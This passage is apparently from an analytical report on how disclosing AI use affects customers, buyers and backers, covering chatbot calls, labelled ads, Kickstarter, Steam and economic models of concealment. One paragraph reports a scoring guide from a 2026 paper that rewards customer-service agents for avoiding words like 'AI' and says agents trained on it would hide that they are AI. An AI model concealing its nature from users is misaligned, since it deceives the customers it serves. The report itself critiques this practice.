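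Execs In The Know's *Why Transparency is a Good AI CX Strategy* gives a more favorable account from practitioners at one of the trade group's events. They said that the vast majority of customers stay when a company discloses the AI immediately and offers the option of a human agent. In some deployments, satisfaction was 93 percent with the AI and 98 percent with people. But customers who dislike AI can choose a human, and their ratings then don't count toward the AI's score.

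Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a better test, using real service calls that language-model agents handle from start to finish. The researchers randomize whether customers on each call hear an additional sentence explaining the use of AI, and they record hang-ups and transfers to human staff. The experiment is more about how to word a disclosure than whether to make one, but that is useful to companies that are legally required to disclose.

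Disclosure can help when the service goes wrong. Li, Zhang and Chang, in *The impact of prior chatbot identity disclosure on customer tolerance*, report three experiments in which people were more tolerant of a chatbot's failure if it had said at the start that it was a chatbot. They thought it more sincere and felt less disgust. RetailWire's *Should retailers continue the chatbot deception?* describes research by Nika Mozafari and colleagues in which disclosure lowered trust and made customers less likely to stay with the company when the service mattered a great deal to them. But when the chatbot could not solve the problem, customers reacted better if they knew it was a chatbot. Mozafari attributes this to people forgiving a chatbot's mistakes more readily than a person's.

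These results imply a simple rule for a company that cares only about keeping customers. Suppose disclosure loses D customers per hundred when the chatbot solves the problem and saves G per hundred when it fails, and the chatbot fails in a share f of cases. Disclosure pays if f × G is greater than (1 − f) × D, which is the same as

f > D / (D + G).

If D is 4 and G is 12, disclosure saves more customers than it loses when the chatbot fails more than a quarter of the time. With a failure rate of one in ten, it would save 1.2 customers per hundred and lose 3.6. This reason for disclosing therefore gets weaker as chatbots improve. Under this rule, a company might also be tempted to disclose only after a failure, though customers could well see that as an excuse. Li and colleagues tested disclosure before the failure, and the sincerity they measured may depend on that timing.

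Customers can also behave worse when an agent doesn't disclose what it is. *Chatbots in Disguise* reports two-round laboratory experiments about complaints on a food-delivery platform. The agent identified itself as a chatbot, as ChatGPT or as a human, or gave no identity. Only people who were given no identity behaved strategically to a significant degree, and they were also the least satisfied. They reported fewer negative emotions than the others but expressed themselves more negatively, as one would expect if they were exaggerating their complaints to get a better offer. An agent that falsely claimed to be human might avoid this problem, so the finding is a stronger argument against withholding an agent's identity than against lying about it.

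Some developers nevertheless treat disclosure as a defect. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) includes a scoring guide for customer service dialogues with a section on "identity neutrality". A reply that avoids words such as "AI" and "machine" earns two points, while "I am an AI assistant" earns none. The stated purpose is to avoid raising users' doubts about the source of the service. Agents trained or selected on scores like these will tend to conceal that they are AI, even if no manager at the company using them decided that they should.

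### Why the penalty ranges from 80 percent to almost nothing

Loan customers who were told at the start of the call that the caller was a chatbot had little else to judge it by, while those told later had already heard it do the job. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Anna AI also disclosed at the start and lost few applicants.

A more important difference is probably how much each group wanted the conversation. The loan customers had not asked for a call, and a machine caller gave them an easy reason to hang up. The drivers had not asked for the call either, but they had registered with the platform to find loads. The applicants had asked the company for a job. The penalty was largest for the loan customers, smaller for the drivers and smallest for the applicants, although the experiments also differ in country, date and technology.

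People also differ in how much they lose by leaving. A loan customer who hangs up loses an offer that a competitor may match, while an applicant who walks out of an interview probably loses the job. A low exit rate may therefore reflect a lack of alternatives rather than willingness to deal with an AI, so a company that sees few hang-ups on its support line should not expect the same on its sales calls.

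People can respond well or badly to AI when the stakes are high. High stakes made disclosure more damaging in Mozafari's research, and the lender's AI did badly when it asked people for money. The job interviews were also high-stakes for applicants, but a person made the decision. This fits the medical experiments, in which resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a doctor. People may mind an AI that gathers information much less than one that decides what happens to them.

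Disclosure also has little effect if people already know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat in writing with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among those who saw no disclosure and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label. In every group, at least 98 percent said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

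A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its persuasive goal. This group's support rose by only 6.3 points. The experiment can't show whether either disclosure would stop people from starting a conversation, because every participant had to exchange at least two rounds of messages.

People are less likely to know already that they are dealing with an AI when they are on the telephone. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes how a radio host in Brisbane talked for several minutes with "Daniel", a caller who wanted to discuss property, before she realised that it was an AI. A formal disclosure would have told the borrowers little, because they could recognise the lender's synthetic voice, but it tells people something new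 when the voice is as convincing as Daniel's. More realistic voices could therefore increase the penalty for disclosure on sales calls, even while people's growing experience of AI reduces it.

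## Market data on labelled advertisements, crowdfunding projects and games

In the freight experiment, the same chatbot called every driver, and only its introduction and manner of speaking changed. Such a clean comparison is rare in market data. A game with an AI label usually also contains AI work, and its developer may have had less money or experience than one who paid an artist, so the label is not necessarily the cause of poor sales.

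### Clicks on labelled advertisements

The 31.5 percent fall in clicks that might deter the furniture maker from labelling her advertisement comes from a field test by researchers at New York University and Emory University. They ran advertisements for beauty products on the Google Display Network, which places banners on websites and in apps and videos. Human experts designed some of the ads, AI modified some of the experts' designs, and AI created others from scratch. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, the ads AI created drew up to 19 percent more clicks than the experts' ads, while AI modifications made no significant difference.

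According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, the baseline for the 31.5 percent is the experts' unlabelled ads, not the same advertisement without a label. The click rates appear in *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a blog post by the marketing software company Dataïads.

| Advertisement | Click rate | Compared with the experts' ads |
|---|---|---|
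| Human expert, no label | 3.73% | |
| Created by AI, no label | 4.44% | +19% |
| AI involved, with a label | 2.56% | −31.5% |

So the 31.5 percent figure compares opposite corners of the four-cell table, and the loss for any one picture is probably larger. If AI had created all the labelled ads from scratch, the label would have cut their click rate by 42 percent, from 4.44 to 2.56 percent. But the labelled group seems to have included modified ads as well, and without a label those did about as well as the experts' ads, so the disclosure penalty is probably between 31 and 42 percent. With the label, the furniture maker's AI picture would go from attracting more clicks than a photograph to attracting fewer.

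The test was small by the standards of online advertising, with 105,999 views and 4,026 clicks across ten versions. If each version had an equal share of the views, the margin of error would put the 31.5 percent figure anywhere from roughly 19 to 44 percent. Both headline figures also follow the words "up to" in the paper's abstract, reproduced in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), so neither is a safe estimate for an average campaign. The advertising industry's trade body nevertheless uses the 31.5 percent figure to argue against blanket labelling, according to PPC Land's *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%*.

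Other tests have produced conflicting results on the quality of AI advertisements and the effect of labelling them. A study of 3,000 American consumers, reported in *AI-Generated Ads Perform Worse Than Human-Made Ones* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2026), found that AI-made ads did worse even when people couldn't tell them apart from human-made ones. EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers* describes a test by the research company MediaScience in which 900 Americans saw video ads with one of four AI labels or none. The labels did not significantly reduce brand choice, memory of the ad or liking for it. But with about 180 people per version, the test could easily have missed a penalty of d = 0.2, about the average in the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues.

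In an experiment from the summer of 2023, disclosure increased responses to advertisements. He, Huang and Meng's *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT-Aided Ads?* tested advertising copy for a shampoo on Weibo, paying to show each post about 48,000 times. Without a label, about 0.25 percent of views led to a response, whether the company's employees, ChatGPT or both together had written the copy. When a post opened by stating that ChatGPT had written it, responses were 48.1 percent higher than for the same copy without the statement. Crediting a person and ChatGPT together raised responses by 30.6 percent.

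These responses included any click or interaction. Most of the increase came from people opening the full text, not from likes, which looks more like curiosity than approval. ChatGPT had been out for about seven months at the time, and He and colleagues expect the attention to fade. Weibo also banned such labels a few days into the experiment, which left only 82 labelled posts.

The same researchers asked 1,055 people to score the copy. The ChatGPT label raised the scores of ChatGPT's copy by 2.96 percent compared with no label, while a human label raised the scores of human copy by 4.17 percent. As with Todasco and Cesare's short stories, the AI label seems to raise scores compared with no label, but slightly less than a human label does.

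### Advertisements that look like AI

People who see no label can still suspect that an image came from AI. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI in disguise*, using data from Taboola, which places advertisements on news sites. In the summer of 2023, Taboola gave advertisers a free AI image generator and did not tell viewers which images came from it. The data cover more than 16 billion views, but the main comparison uses only a small part of them.

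Advertisers choose when to use AI, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of the images with differences between campaigns. The researchers looked for "sibling" ads, which the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign, some with AI images and some with human ones. They found 4,633 such ads from 202 advertisers. AI images had a higher click rate overall (0.76 percent against 0.65 percent), but the advantage disappeared among sibling ads. The margin of error for the sibling comparison runs from about 13 percent fewer clicks for AI images to 6 percent more.

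Five people then rated each image on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 (definitely human-made) to 1 (definitely AI-generated). The estimated advantage of an AI image over a human-made image with the same score was

0.287 − 0.518 × score,

measured in log odds. Clicks are rare enough here that the exponential of this number is close to the ratio of click rates. At a score of 0 the ratio is e^0.287, or 1.33, so an AI image that looks entirely human gets about 33 percent more clicks. The advantage disappears at a score of 0.55, and an image that looks entirely like AI gets about 21 percent fewer clicks. The average AI image scored 0.49, close to the break-even point, which is why there was no gain on average.

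However, nobody randomly assigned images to look like AI. Raters may have called a picture AI-generated because it was garish or contained garbled text, and viewers may avoid such pictures whether AI or a person made them. Exner and colleagues adjusted for features such as colour and realism but could not measure everything that makes a picture look wrong. Human-made images that looked like AI also had a lower click rate (0.55 percent against 0.67 percent), which could reflect either suspicion of AI or dislike of the pictures themselves. If suspicion is the cause, the result matches Nielsen Norman Group's website test, in which a photograph could fare worse because people took it for AI.

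About 47 percent of the AI images looked human-made to most raters, even though they came from Stable Diffusion 2, a model now several generations old. *AI in disguise*, a set of slides by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, reports that images from newer models still vary in how much they look like AI. As more of them pass for photographs, viewers will be less likely to penalise an advertiser on suspicion if she doesn't disclose AI use, and she will have more to lose by adding a label.

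### AI labels on car reviews

A label can affect clicks and sales in opposite directions. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment on an Asian car-selling website from November 2024 to August 2025. The 152,634 users in the experiment saw product pages with either no summary of customer reviews or one of six versions. Each version listed either a car's strengths and weaknesses or only its strengths, under a heading that credited AI, a human editor or nobody. The cars cost about $62,000 on average.

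The main analysis uses 427,368 observations, each pairing a user with a car. The table shows how often users asked for a dealer appointment or bought the car. It omits the human labels.

| Summary | Dealer appointment | Purchase | Number of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses, no label | 2.51% | 0.10% | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, AI label | 2.97% | 0.05% | 38 |
| Strengths only, no label | 2.70% | 0.12% | 85 |
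| Strengths only, AI label | 2.47% | 0.12% | 87 |

On the balanced summaries, the AI label increased appointments by 18 percent but cut purchases by nearly half, so measuring appointments alone would have made the label look good for business. Because purchases were rare, the margin of error for the fall is wide, from roughly 23 to 65 percent, but the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that people trust an AI to have read all the reviews, so the label makes both the strengths and the weaknesses more convincing. The strengths then persuade buyers to visit, while the weaknesses matter more when they have to commit $62,000. The results for summaries that listed only strengths fit this explanation badly. If the label made strengths more convincing, it should have increased appointments for these summaries, but appointments fell by about 9 percent and purchases stayed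 the same. The researchers state in their slides that AI disclosure "boosts purchase" for these summaries, but this is true only relative to other groups, such as users who saw no summary, and not relative to users who saw the same summary without the label.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to sellers, because the website wrote the summaries, not the car makers. Buyers may judge an AI that summarises other people's opinions quite differently from one that draws the product.

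### Kickstarter's disclosure rule

Kickstarter is a crowdfunding site where backers pledge money towards projects such as board games, films and gadgets. The creator receives the money only if the pledges reach a set goal. On 29 August 2023 the site began requiring creators to state whether and how they had used AI. It displays their answers on the project page under the heading "Use of AI". Its reviewers can ask for evidence, and it can suspend projects whose creators fail to disclose AI use.

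In *How to Disclose?*, Ning Wang and Chen Liang used this rule to estimate the penalty for disclosure. They collected 35,832 projects that ended within about a year before or after the change, and counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained a word from a list of AI terms. They then compared these projects with all the others using difference-in-differences.

The outcome was the natural logarithm of the money pledged, and the estimate was −0.507. This does not mean a fall of 50.7 percent. A difference in logarithms corresponds to a ratio, and

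e^(−0.507) = 0.602,

so AI-related projects raised 39.8 percent less than they would have if they had followed the same trend as the others. A project on course for $1,000 would have raised about $602. For the number of backers the estimate was −0.273, which gives a ratio of 0.761 and a fall of 23.9 percent. Dividing 0.602 by 0.761 gives 0.79, which implies that each remaining backer also pledged about 21 percent less.

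The logarithm gives small projects a lot of influence. Wang and Liang added $1 to every total to include projects that raised nothing. On this scale, a fall from $50 to zero counts as much as a fall from $51,000 to about $1,000. The 39.8 percent is therefore not the share of Kickstarter's AI-related money that disappeared. The share of projects that reached their goal, which is less affected by this problem, fell by 5.7 percentage points.

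### Whether the Kickstarter estimate measures disclosure

Projects count as AI-related if they match a keyword list, which does not identify those that disclosed AI use. The list includes terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", so it matches a home robot whose main selling point is its AI. The robot's backers knew about the AI before the rule and would have learned little from a new section on the page. The list would also match the project of a novelist who promised that she had not used ChatGPT.

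Of the projects after the rule, 1,220 (5.9 percent) disclosed AI use, and the keywords matched 1,185 of these. Over the whole period, the keywords matched 14.9 percent of projects. If that share was the same after the rule, about 3,060 of the later projects were AI-related, and roughly three in five of those disclosed no AI use.

If disclosure caused the whole fall, its effect on the projects that disclosed must have been much larger than the average. Only 39 percent of AI-related projects disclosed, so an average effect of −0.507 across all of them implies an effect of about −1.3 on those that did, or a loss of 73 percent. AI-related projects may instead have become less popular for reasons unrelated to the rule. Chatbots and image generators were spreading quickly in 2023 and 2024, so later AI projects may have been hastier or less original, and backers may have tired of them. The two groups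 had followed similar trends in the year before the rule, which is some evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule out a change that began that autumn. Checking whether funding also fell for AI-related projects that disclosed nothing would help distinguish the two explanations.

Wang and Liang addressed the problem with a second test that used actual disclosures. They matched each project that disclosed AI use to a similar project from before the rule, did the same for projects that did not disclose, and compared the changes between the two groups. In this sample of 4,880 projects, the estimate for funding was −1.003, a fall of 63 percent.

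This test's projects from after the rule are suitable, but the earlier ones may not be. Kickstarter had not yet asked about AI, so nobody knows whether the earlier matches had used it. If most had not, the test compares projects that used AI and disclosed it with projects that did neither, and the 63 percent figure includes any loss of quality from using AI. The keyword test is better in this respect because its earlier projects at least mentioned AI, but most of its later ones carried no label. Together the tests make a substantial penalty plausible but don't provide a reliable figure for it.

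Bai, Yao and Xu (2026), in *The Transparency Penalty Unraveled*, also found lower funding among Kickstarter projects that disclosed AI use. They weighted 41,073 projects so that those with and without a disclosure had similar measured characteristics on average. Disclosing AI-made pictures was associated with a smaller loss of funding than disclosing AI-made text, and this gap was larger when the AI content was part of the final product than when it was only in the marketing. Weighting cannot adjust for unrecorded characteristics, such as how much care a creator took, so this study does not separate the effect of using AI from the effect of disclosing it either.

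### Detail, sincerity and enthusiasm

Creators who must disclose can still choose their words, and Wang and Liang compared different kinds of disclosure among the 20,514 later projects. They used a language model to classify whether AI had produced most of the project's output and to score each statement for detail and for how personal and honest it sounded. They used separate software to measure how positive the tone was. The percentages below, converted from the regression estimates, show how much less money projects with disclosures raised than similar projects without them.

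| Feature of the disclosure | Projects without it | Projects with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI was central to the output | −74% | −88% |
| Detailed explanation | −84% | −59% |
| Personal and sincere | −86% | −54% |
| Very positive tone | −71% | −84% |

These losses are much too large to come from a short statement alone. Projects that disclose AI use differ in many ways from those that don't, and creators who write a careful disclosure probably also run a better campaign. The differences across each row are more informative than the losses, but they could also reflect these other differences between projects.

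Four small experiments support the pattern. Participants in each saw one of two versions of a disclosure adapted from a real campaign and rated their willingness to pledge on a seven-point scale. Willingness was 1.9 when AI had done most of the work and 4.6 when it had done little. More detail raised it from 3.2 to 4.8, and a more sincere tone raised it from 2.7 to 4.3. It fell from 4.6 to 3.2 when the creator gushed about AI. Participants also found that creator less competent and were more likely to suspect "AI washing", or exaggerating what a product's AI can do.

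Only about 33 people remained in each group after exclusions, and nobody saw a campaign without a disclosure. The experiments therefore show that some disclosures do better than others, but they cannot show whether any wording removes the penalty. A detailed disclosure suits a creator who used AI only to tidy her sketches, but the choice is harder for a creator who used AI for most of the work, because the detail would also reveal how much AI did.

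### Reviews of games on Steam

Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, has shown AI disclosures on its product pages since early 2024. Burton (2025), in *AI in Games*, analysed paid games released between January and October 2025 for the market research company Game Oracle. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reports that 17.9 percent of the 9,879 games in the sample disclosed AI use. After adjustments for publisher, developer experience and type of game, games with a disclosure had about 53 percent fewer reviews in their first month than games without one.

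Burton compared reviews because only developers know their own sales. Analysts often assume about 30 sales for every review. The exact multiplier does not affect the percentage gap if it is the same for both groups. If a game without AI has 100 reviews and a similar game with AI has 47, the estimated sales are 3,000 and 1,410, again a gap of 53 percent. But a disclosure might also affect how many buyers write a review. If one in 20 buyers of the AI game wrote one, because some wanted to complain, its sales would be only 940 and the gap would be 69 percent. If one in 40 did, the gap would shrink to 37 percent. Burton also had to count reviews by people who had bought the game elsewhere.

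Burton set out to estimate what a developer loses by using AI, so the 53 percent figure includes both the effect of the label and any effect of AI on the game itself. Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less* reports that, among games with at least 100 reviews, those with a disclosure had an average rating of 84.6 percent, compared with 88.3 percent for the rest. Players may have rated these games lower because of the label, or the games may have been slightly worse.

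Weaker games may also be more likely to use AI. A developer who can't afford an artist has more reason to use an image generator than a studio with artists on staff, and someone who releases a game every few weeks has more reason still. Before adjustment, games with a disclosure averaged four reviews and games without one averaged seven, a gap of 43 percent. Burton's adjustments cover some of these differences between developers and did not shrink the gap. This suggests that inexperience doesn't explain all of it, although the adjusted and unadjusted percentages may come from different kinds of average.

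Burton's adjustments do not account for effort and talent, which no database records. Suppose low-effort games get a tenth as many reviews as others, and make up 73 percent of games that disclose AI but only 30 percent of the rest. The disclosing games would then average 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.1 = 0.343 of a normal game's reviews, and the others 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.73. The ratio is 0.47, so the entire 53 percent gap would appear even if the label had no effect. A difference that stark may be unlikely after the adjustments, but a milder one could account for a good part of the gap.

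PC Gamer quotes Game Oracle's own test of whether a hidden factor could explain the penalty. The factor would have to nearly triple the odds of AI use and also reduce reviews by 22 percent. Taken literally, this can't be right, because a factor that cuts reviews by 22 percent could produce a gap of at most 22 percent, even if every AI game had it and no other game did. The 22 percent may refer to one step on a graded scale, but readers can't tell from the quote how strong the hidden factor would need to be.

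Game Oracle also found the largest penalty among experienced developers with good prospects, and no difference among low-quality games. This could be because players check the disclosure only on games they are seriously considering, or because established studios tend to use AI on their less ambitious projects.

### A census of Steam games

*Three years of AI on Steam*, by the pseudonymous analyst fragwyz, found a similar gap in a larger data set, which covers all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. By the end of that period, about one in three new games disclosed AI use. Among games released in the same month, those with a disclosure were about 55 percent as likely as the others to reach 100 reviews, and this ratio had not improved in two years.

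Over the period, the number of new games without a disclosure rose from about 1,030 to 1,320 a month, and the number with one rose from almost none to about 530. Many of the additional games might not exist without AI, because their developers could not have afforded the art. If so, by letting more people release games, AI could lower the average success of labelled games without making any particular game less successful.

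The disclosures fit this explanation. In the sample, 72 percent of failed games mentioned AI art, compared with 57 percent of successful ones, while successful games were three times as likely to mention AI voices or translation. The typical failed game disclosed its AI use in 13 words and the typical successful one in 22. Successful games were also more likely to describe the AI's role as minor (59 percent against 41) or to mention that people had checked its work (21 percent against 12). As with the Kickstarter result on detailed disclosures, the cause is unclear. Careful wording may reassure buyers, or studios with the money for a marketing department may produce both better wording and better games.

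Using archived copies of the product pages, fragwyz found that 22 percent of the AI games with significant revenue had added the disclosure after release, many of them around the time Steam rewrote its rule in January 2026. *Crime Scene Cleaner* added its disclosure 20 months after release. The census counts such games as successful AI games, although their first buyers saw no label. It may therefore understate how much disclosure harmed games that carried the label from the start.

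### Separating AI use from its disclosure

The gap in Steam reviews can be treated as the effect of the label multiplied by the effect of other differences between the games. Games with a disclosure get 0.47 times as many reviews as similar games without one. If weaker developers and weaker AI art would have reduced reviews to 0.70 of the normal level even without a label, the label reduces them by a further factor of 0.47 ÷ 0.70 = 0.67, a loss of 33 percent. If those differences would have reduced reviews to 0.47 of the normal level, the label does no harm. No available data set shows how much they reduce reviews without a label, because measuring this would require a group of games known to have used AI and not disclosed it.

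Undisclosed AI use in the comparison group also makes the penalty harder to measure. Burton assumes that developers follow Steam's disclosure rule. Wang and Liang argue that any cheating on Kickstarter would make their estimate too small, but it could also make it too large. Creators who conceal AI use may get cheaper or better pictures without the penalty for the label. Their success would then raise the average of the supposedly human-made group and make disclosure look more damaging than it is.

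Games that added a disclosure late would allow a comparison without the differences in talent and budget that confound the others. A game changes little between the day before its label appears and the day after, so a researcher could compare its weekly reviews before and after the label with those of games of the same age whose labels never changed. But most games sell best in their first weeks, and by the time a late label appears, the buyers who care most about AI may already have bought the game or heard about its use of AI elsewhere.

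## Economic models of the choice to disclose or conceal

No data set lists the games that used AI without disclosing it, but economists can use models to work out who would gain from concealing it. The oldest such argument implies that nobody would, because buyers would take silence as a sign of AI use.

### Why silence should reveal AI use

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl sell equally attractive illustrations. Ann draws everything by hand, Ben uses AI for the backgrounds, and Carl generates the whole picture. Buyers who knew this would pay $100 for Ann's work, $70 for Ben's and $40 for Carl's. If all three keep quiet, buyers can't tell them apart and pay the average, $70.

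Ann can do better by proving that she drew her picture, which then sells for $100. Buyers now know that a silent seller is either Ben or Carl, so the price of an unexplained picture falls to $55. Ben then does better by proving how little he used AI, which gets him $70. Only Carl is still silent, so buyers pay him $40, the same as if he had disclosed everything.

Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that it works even with a single seller. His example is a box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says it contains at least six, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold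 facts but can't misreport them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

If this described the market for AI work, labelling laws would be unnecessary, because human makers would prove that they had used no AI and buyers would assume that everyone else had used it.

### Where the argument breaks down

Grossman's result requires claims that anyone can check after the sale at no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. Ann's claim that she drew her picture without AI would appeal to buyers, but nothing in the finished picture proves it. She could film herself drawing, but that takes time and many buyers won't watch.

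Suppose convincing proof costs $50. Ann would keep only $50 of her $100, less than the $55 she would get if buyers assumed her picture was Ben's or Carl's. So nobody pays for proof, and all three pictures sell for $70. Ann loses $30 and Carl gains $30. If proof costs $20, Ann will pay for it and keep $80, but Ben may not, because he would keep $50 with proof and get $55 if buyers couldn't tell his picture from Carl's.

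Ben's position may be even worse than these prices suggest. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) cites auction experiments by Mandel and Imas in which even slight AI involvement greatly reduced what people would pay for art. If buyers would pay Ben only $45 once they knew about the backgrounds, he would gain almost nothing by being honest about his methods.

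Ann could write "no AI used" at no cost, but so could Carl. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) distinguishes signals that are costly enough to make deception unprofitable from conventional signals like this one, which are reliable only if other people punish lying. This may be why the advertising employee who denied using AI did no better than one who said nothing. According to McGurk and Khachaturov, for a "human-made" label to be credible, the price premium must be larger than the cost of proving the claim and smaller than the cost of faking it.

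Grossman also considered quality that is too expensive to check. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay for breakdowns, which are easy to observe and more common in bad cars. The nearest equivalent for Ann would be to promise compensation if an AI detector flags her picture. Suppose the promise adds $30 to the price, and the detector flags 60 percent of AI pictures and 40 percent of human ones. The compensation must be at least $50 to stop Carl from making the same promise, because 0.6 × $50 = $30. Ann would then pay out $20 on average and keep only $10 of the premium. If the detector instead flagged 95 percent of AI pictures and 1 percent of human ones, $32 would be enough to deter Carl and would cost Ann about 32 cents on average. Ann's ability to prove her honesty therefore depends heavily on how rarely detectors flag human pictures.

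Unravelling also requires buyers to treat silence as bad news. Milgrom's result holds only if the buyer can tell that the seller is withholding something. A viewer looking at an ordinary picture may not wonder about AI, and the picture itself usually won't prompt the question. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, finds that people generally can't distinguish AI content from human content better than chance. *Beauty Is Human* notes that people tend to credit well-liked pictures to human artists, so Carl's best pictures are the least likely to arouse suspicion.

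People are often too trusting even when they know that someone is withholding information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence, and senders' beliefs about receivers' reactions were accurate on average. Similarly, research reviewed by Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) in *When Life Gives You AI* found that makers of healthy food products tend to publish nutrition facts voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy ones often do not.

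When unravelling fails, sellers who lose by disclosing AI involvement need some other incentive to disclose it. Labelling rules are meant to provide that incentive, so they depend on detecting and punishing concealment.

### A model of concealment on a platform

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model a platform such as YouTube that requires creators to label AI work but can't always tell who has complied. Human-made work is worth 1 to viewers, and AI-made work is worth v, which can be higher or lower than 1. The other quantities are:

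- f, the fraction of that value that remains once viewers know AI was involved (a disclosure penalty of 40 percent means f = 0.6)
- β, the probability that the platform's detector catches unlabelled AI work
- k, the fraction that remains after viewers also learn that the creator hid it
- p, the penalty the platform then imposes, such as showing the work to fewer people

The letter p stood for the chance of exposure in the simple model of concealment at the start, a role that β now has.

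A creator who has used AI and discloses it earns fv. If she conceals it, she earns the full v when the detector misses her, and fkv − p when it catches her. The platform's commission and the cost of using the AI are the same either way, so they drop out of the comparison. Concealment pays when

(1 − β)v + β(fkv − p) > fv.

Moving the terms that contain f to one side gives

v(1 − β) − pβ > fv(1 − kβ),

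and dividing by v(1 − kβ) gives the rule:

f < [v(1 − β) − pβ] / [v(1 − kβ)].

Wu and colleagues use β = 0.6 and k = 0.8 in their charts. If AI work is as good as human work (v = 1) and there is no penalty, the right-hand side is 0.4 / 0.52, or about 0.77. Any creator who would lose more than 23 percent by disclosing is therefore better off concealing, even though the detector catches most concealed work.

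### How large the penalty has to be

Rearranging the rule gives the smallest penalty that makes concealment worse than disclosure:

p = v[(1 − β) − f(1 − kβ)] / β.

Two figures cited earlier show how much the required penalty can vary. Purchases fell 79.7 percent when a chatbot disclosed itself on a sales call, which corresponds to f = 0.203. A creator facing that loss would earn 0.203 by disclosing and 0.497 on average by concealing, so the penalty must be at least 0.49 to deter her from concealing, or about half of what the work would earn without a label. *How to Disclose?* estimated a 39.8 percent fall in money pledged on Kickstarter, which corresponds to f = 0.602 and requires a penalty of only about 0.14.

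These numbers are illustrative. Wu and colleagues chose β and k as examples and did not estimate them from data. Neither fall comes from a content platform, and the Kickstarter estimate may include more than the effect of disclosure. The required penalty also depends heavily on the detection rate, as the table shows for v = 1 and k = 0.8.

| Detection rate β | Penalty needed if disclosure costs 79.7% | Penalty needed if disclosure costs 39.8% |
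|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.13 | 3.46 |
| 0.3 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | none |

Wu and colleagues assume that β is above one half, so the first two rows fall outside the range they model, but the same algebra applies. If a platform catches one concealed work in ten, taking away everything the work earned would be far too little to deter concealment. The penalty would have to be worth several times those earnings, as closing the creator's account might be.

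Viewers' anger at being deceived does little to deter the creators who have most to lose by disclosing. In the model, k reduces only the value left after the disclosure penalty, which is 20.3 percent for a creator who loses 79.7 percent. Even if viewers rejected exposed work completely (k = 0), the platform would need a penalty of about 0.33 to deter this creator at a detection rate of 0.6. If the disclosure penalty were 39.8 percent, the same viewer reaction would be enough to deter concealment alone.

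This result depends on each creator making only one work. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure damages trust in the person, which can reduce the creator's later earnings. If being caught cut the earnings from each of her next ten works by 5 percent, the total loss would be about 0.5, enough to deter even the creator with f = 0.203. An established illustrator may therefore need no formal penalty to discourage concealment, but someone posting from a throwaway account has no reputation to lose.

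### Creators who stop using AI

A creator can also do the work by hand, and a penalty for concealing AI use may lead creators to do that rather than disclose. In their charts, Wu and colleagues set the platform's commission at 30 percent and the cost of human work at 0.5, so a human-made piece earns a profit of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Suppose AI reduces the cost by four fifths, to 0.1. With v = 1 and f = 0.203, disclosed AI work earns 0.7 × 0.203 − 0.1, or about 0.04. Without a penalty, concealed AI work earns about 0.25, so concealment is the most profitable choice.

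As the penalty rises, concealment becomes less profitable than human work at about 0.11 and less profitable than disclosure at 0.49. A penalty between those figures would stop this creator from concealing AI use, but she would switch to human work rather than disclose. Where audiences dislike AI most, an effective disclosure rule may therefore act more like a ban, leading creators to stop using AI instead of labeling it.

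### What happens as AI improves

Wu and colleagues assume that f is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across creators, since some audiences mind AI much more than others. The platform chooses the penalty that maximises its own revenue. As AI improves, the model passes through three regions. At first, creators either work by hand or use AI and disclose it. Then some begin to conceal it. Eventually nobody works by hand, and creators either disclose their AI use or conceal it.

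The table applies their formulas to the same example, with AI at one fifth of the cost of human work.

| Quality of AI work v | Platform's best penalty | Work by hand | Conceal AI | Disclose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 25% | 11% | 64% |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0% | 77% | 23% |

In the middle row, stopping all concealment would require a penalty of about 0.56. The platform sets a lower one because a stricter penalty would also push some creators from good AI work back to human work, which viewers value less. In the last row, the platform sets no penalty because it takes a share of what the content earns, and excellent AI work earns most when viewers don't know it is AI work. More than three quarters of creators then conceal their AI use, although the rule still formally requires disclosure.

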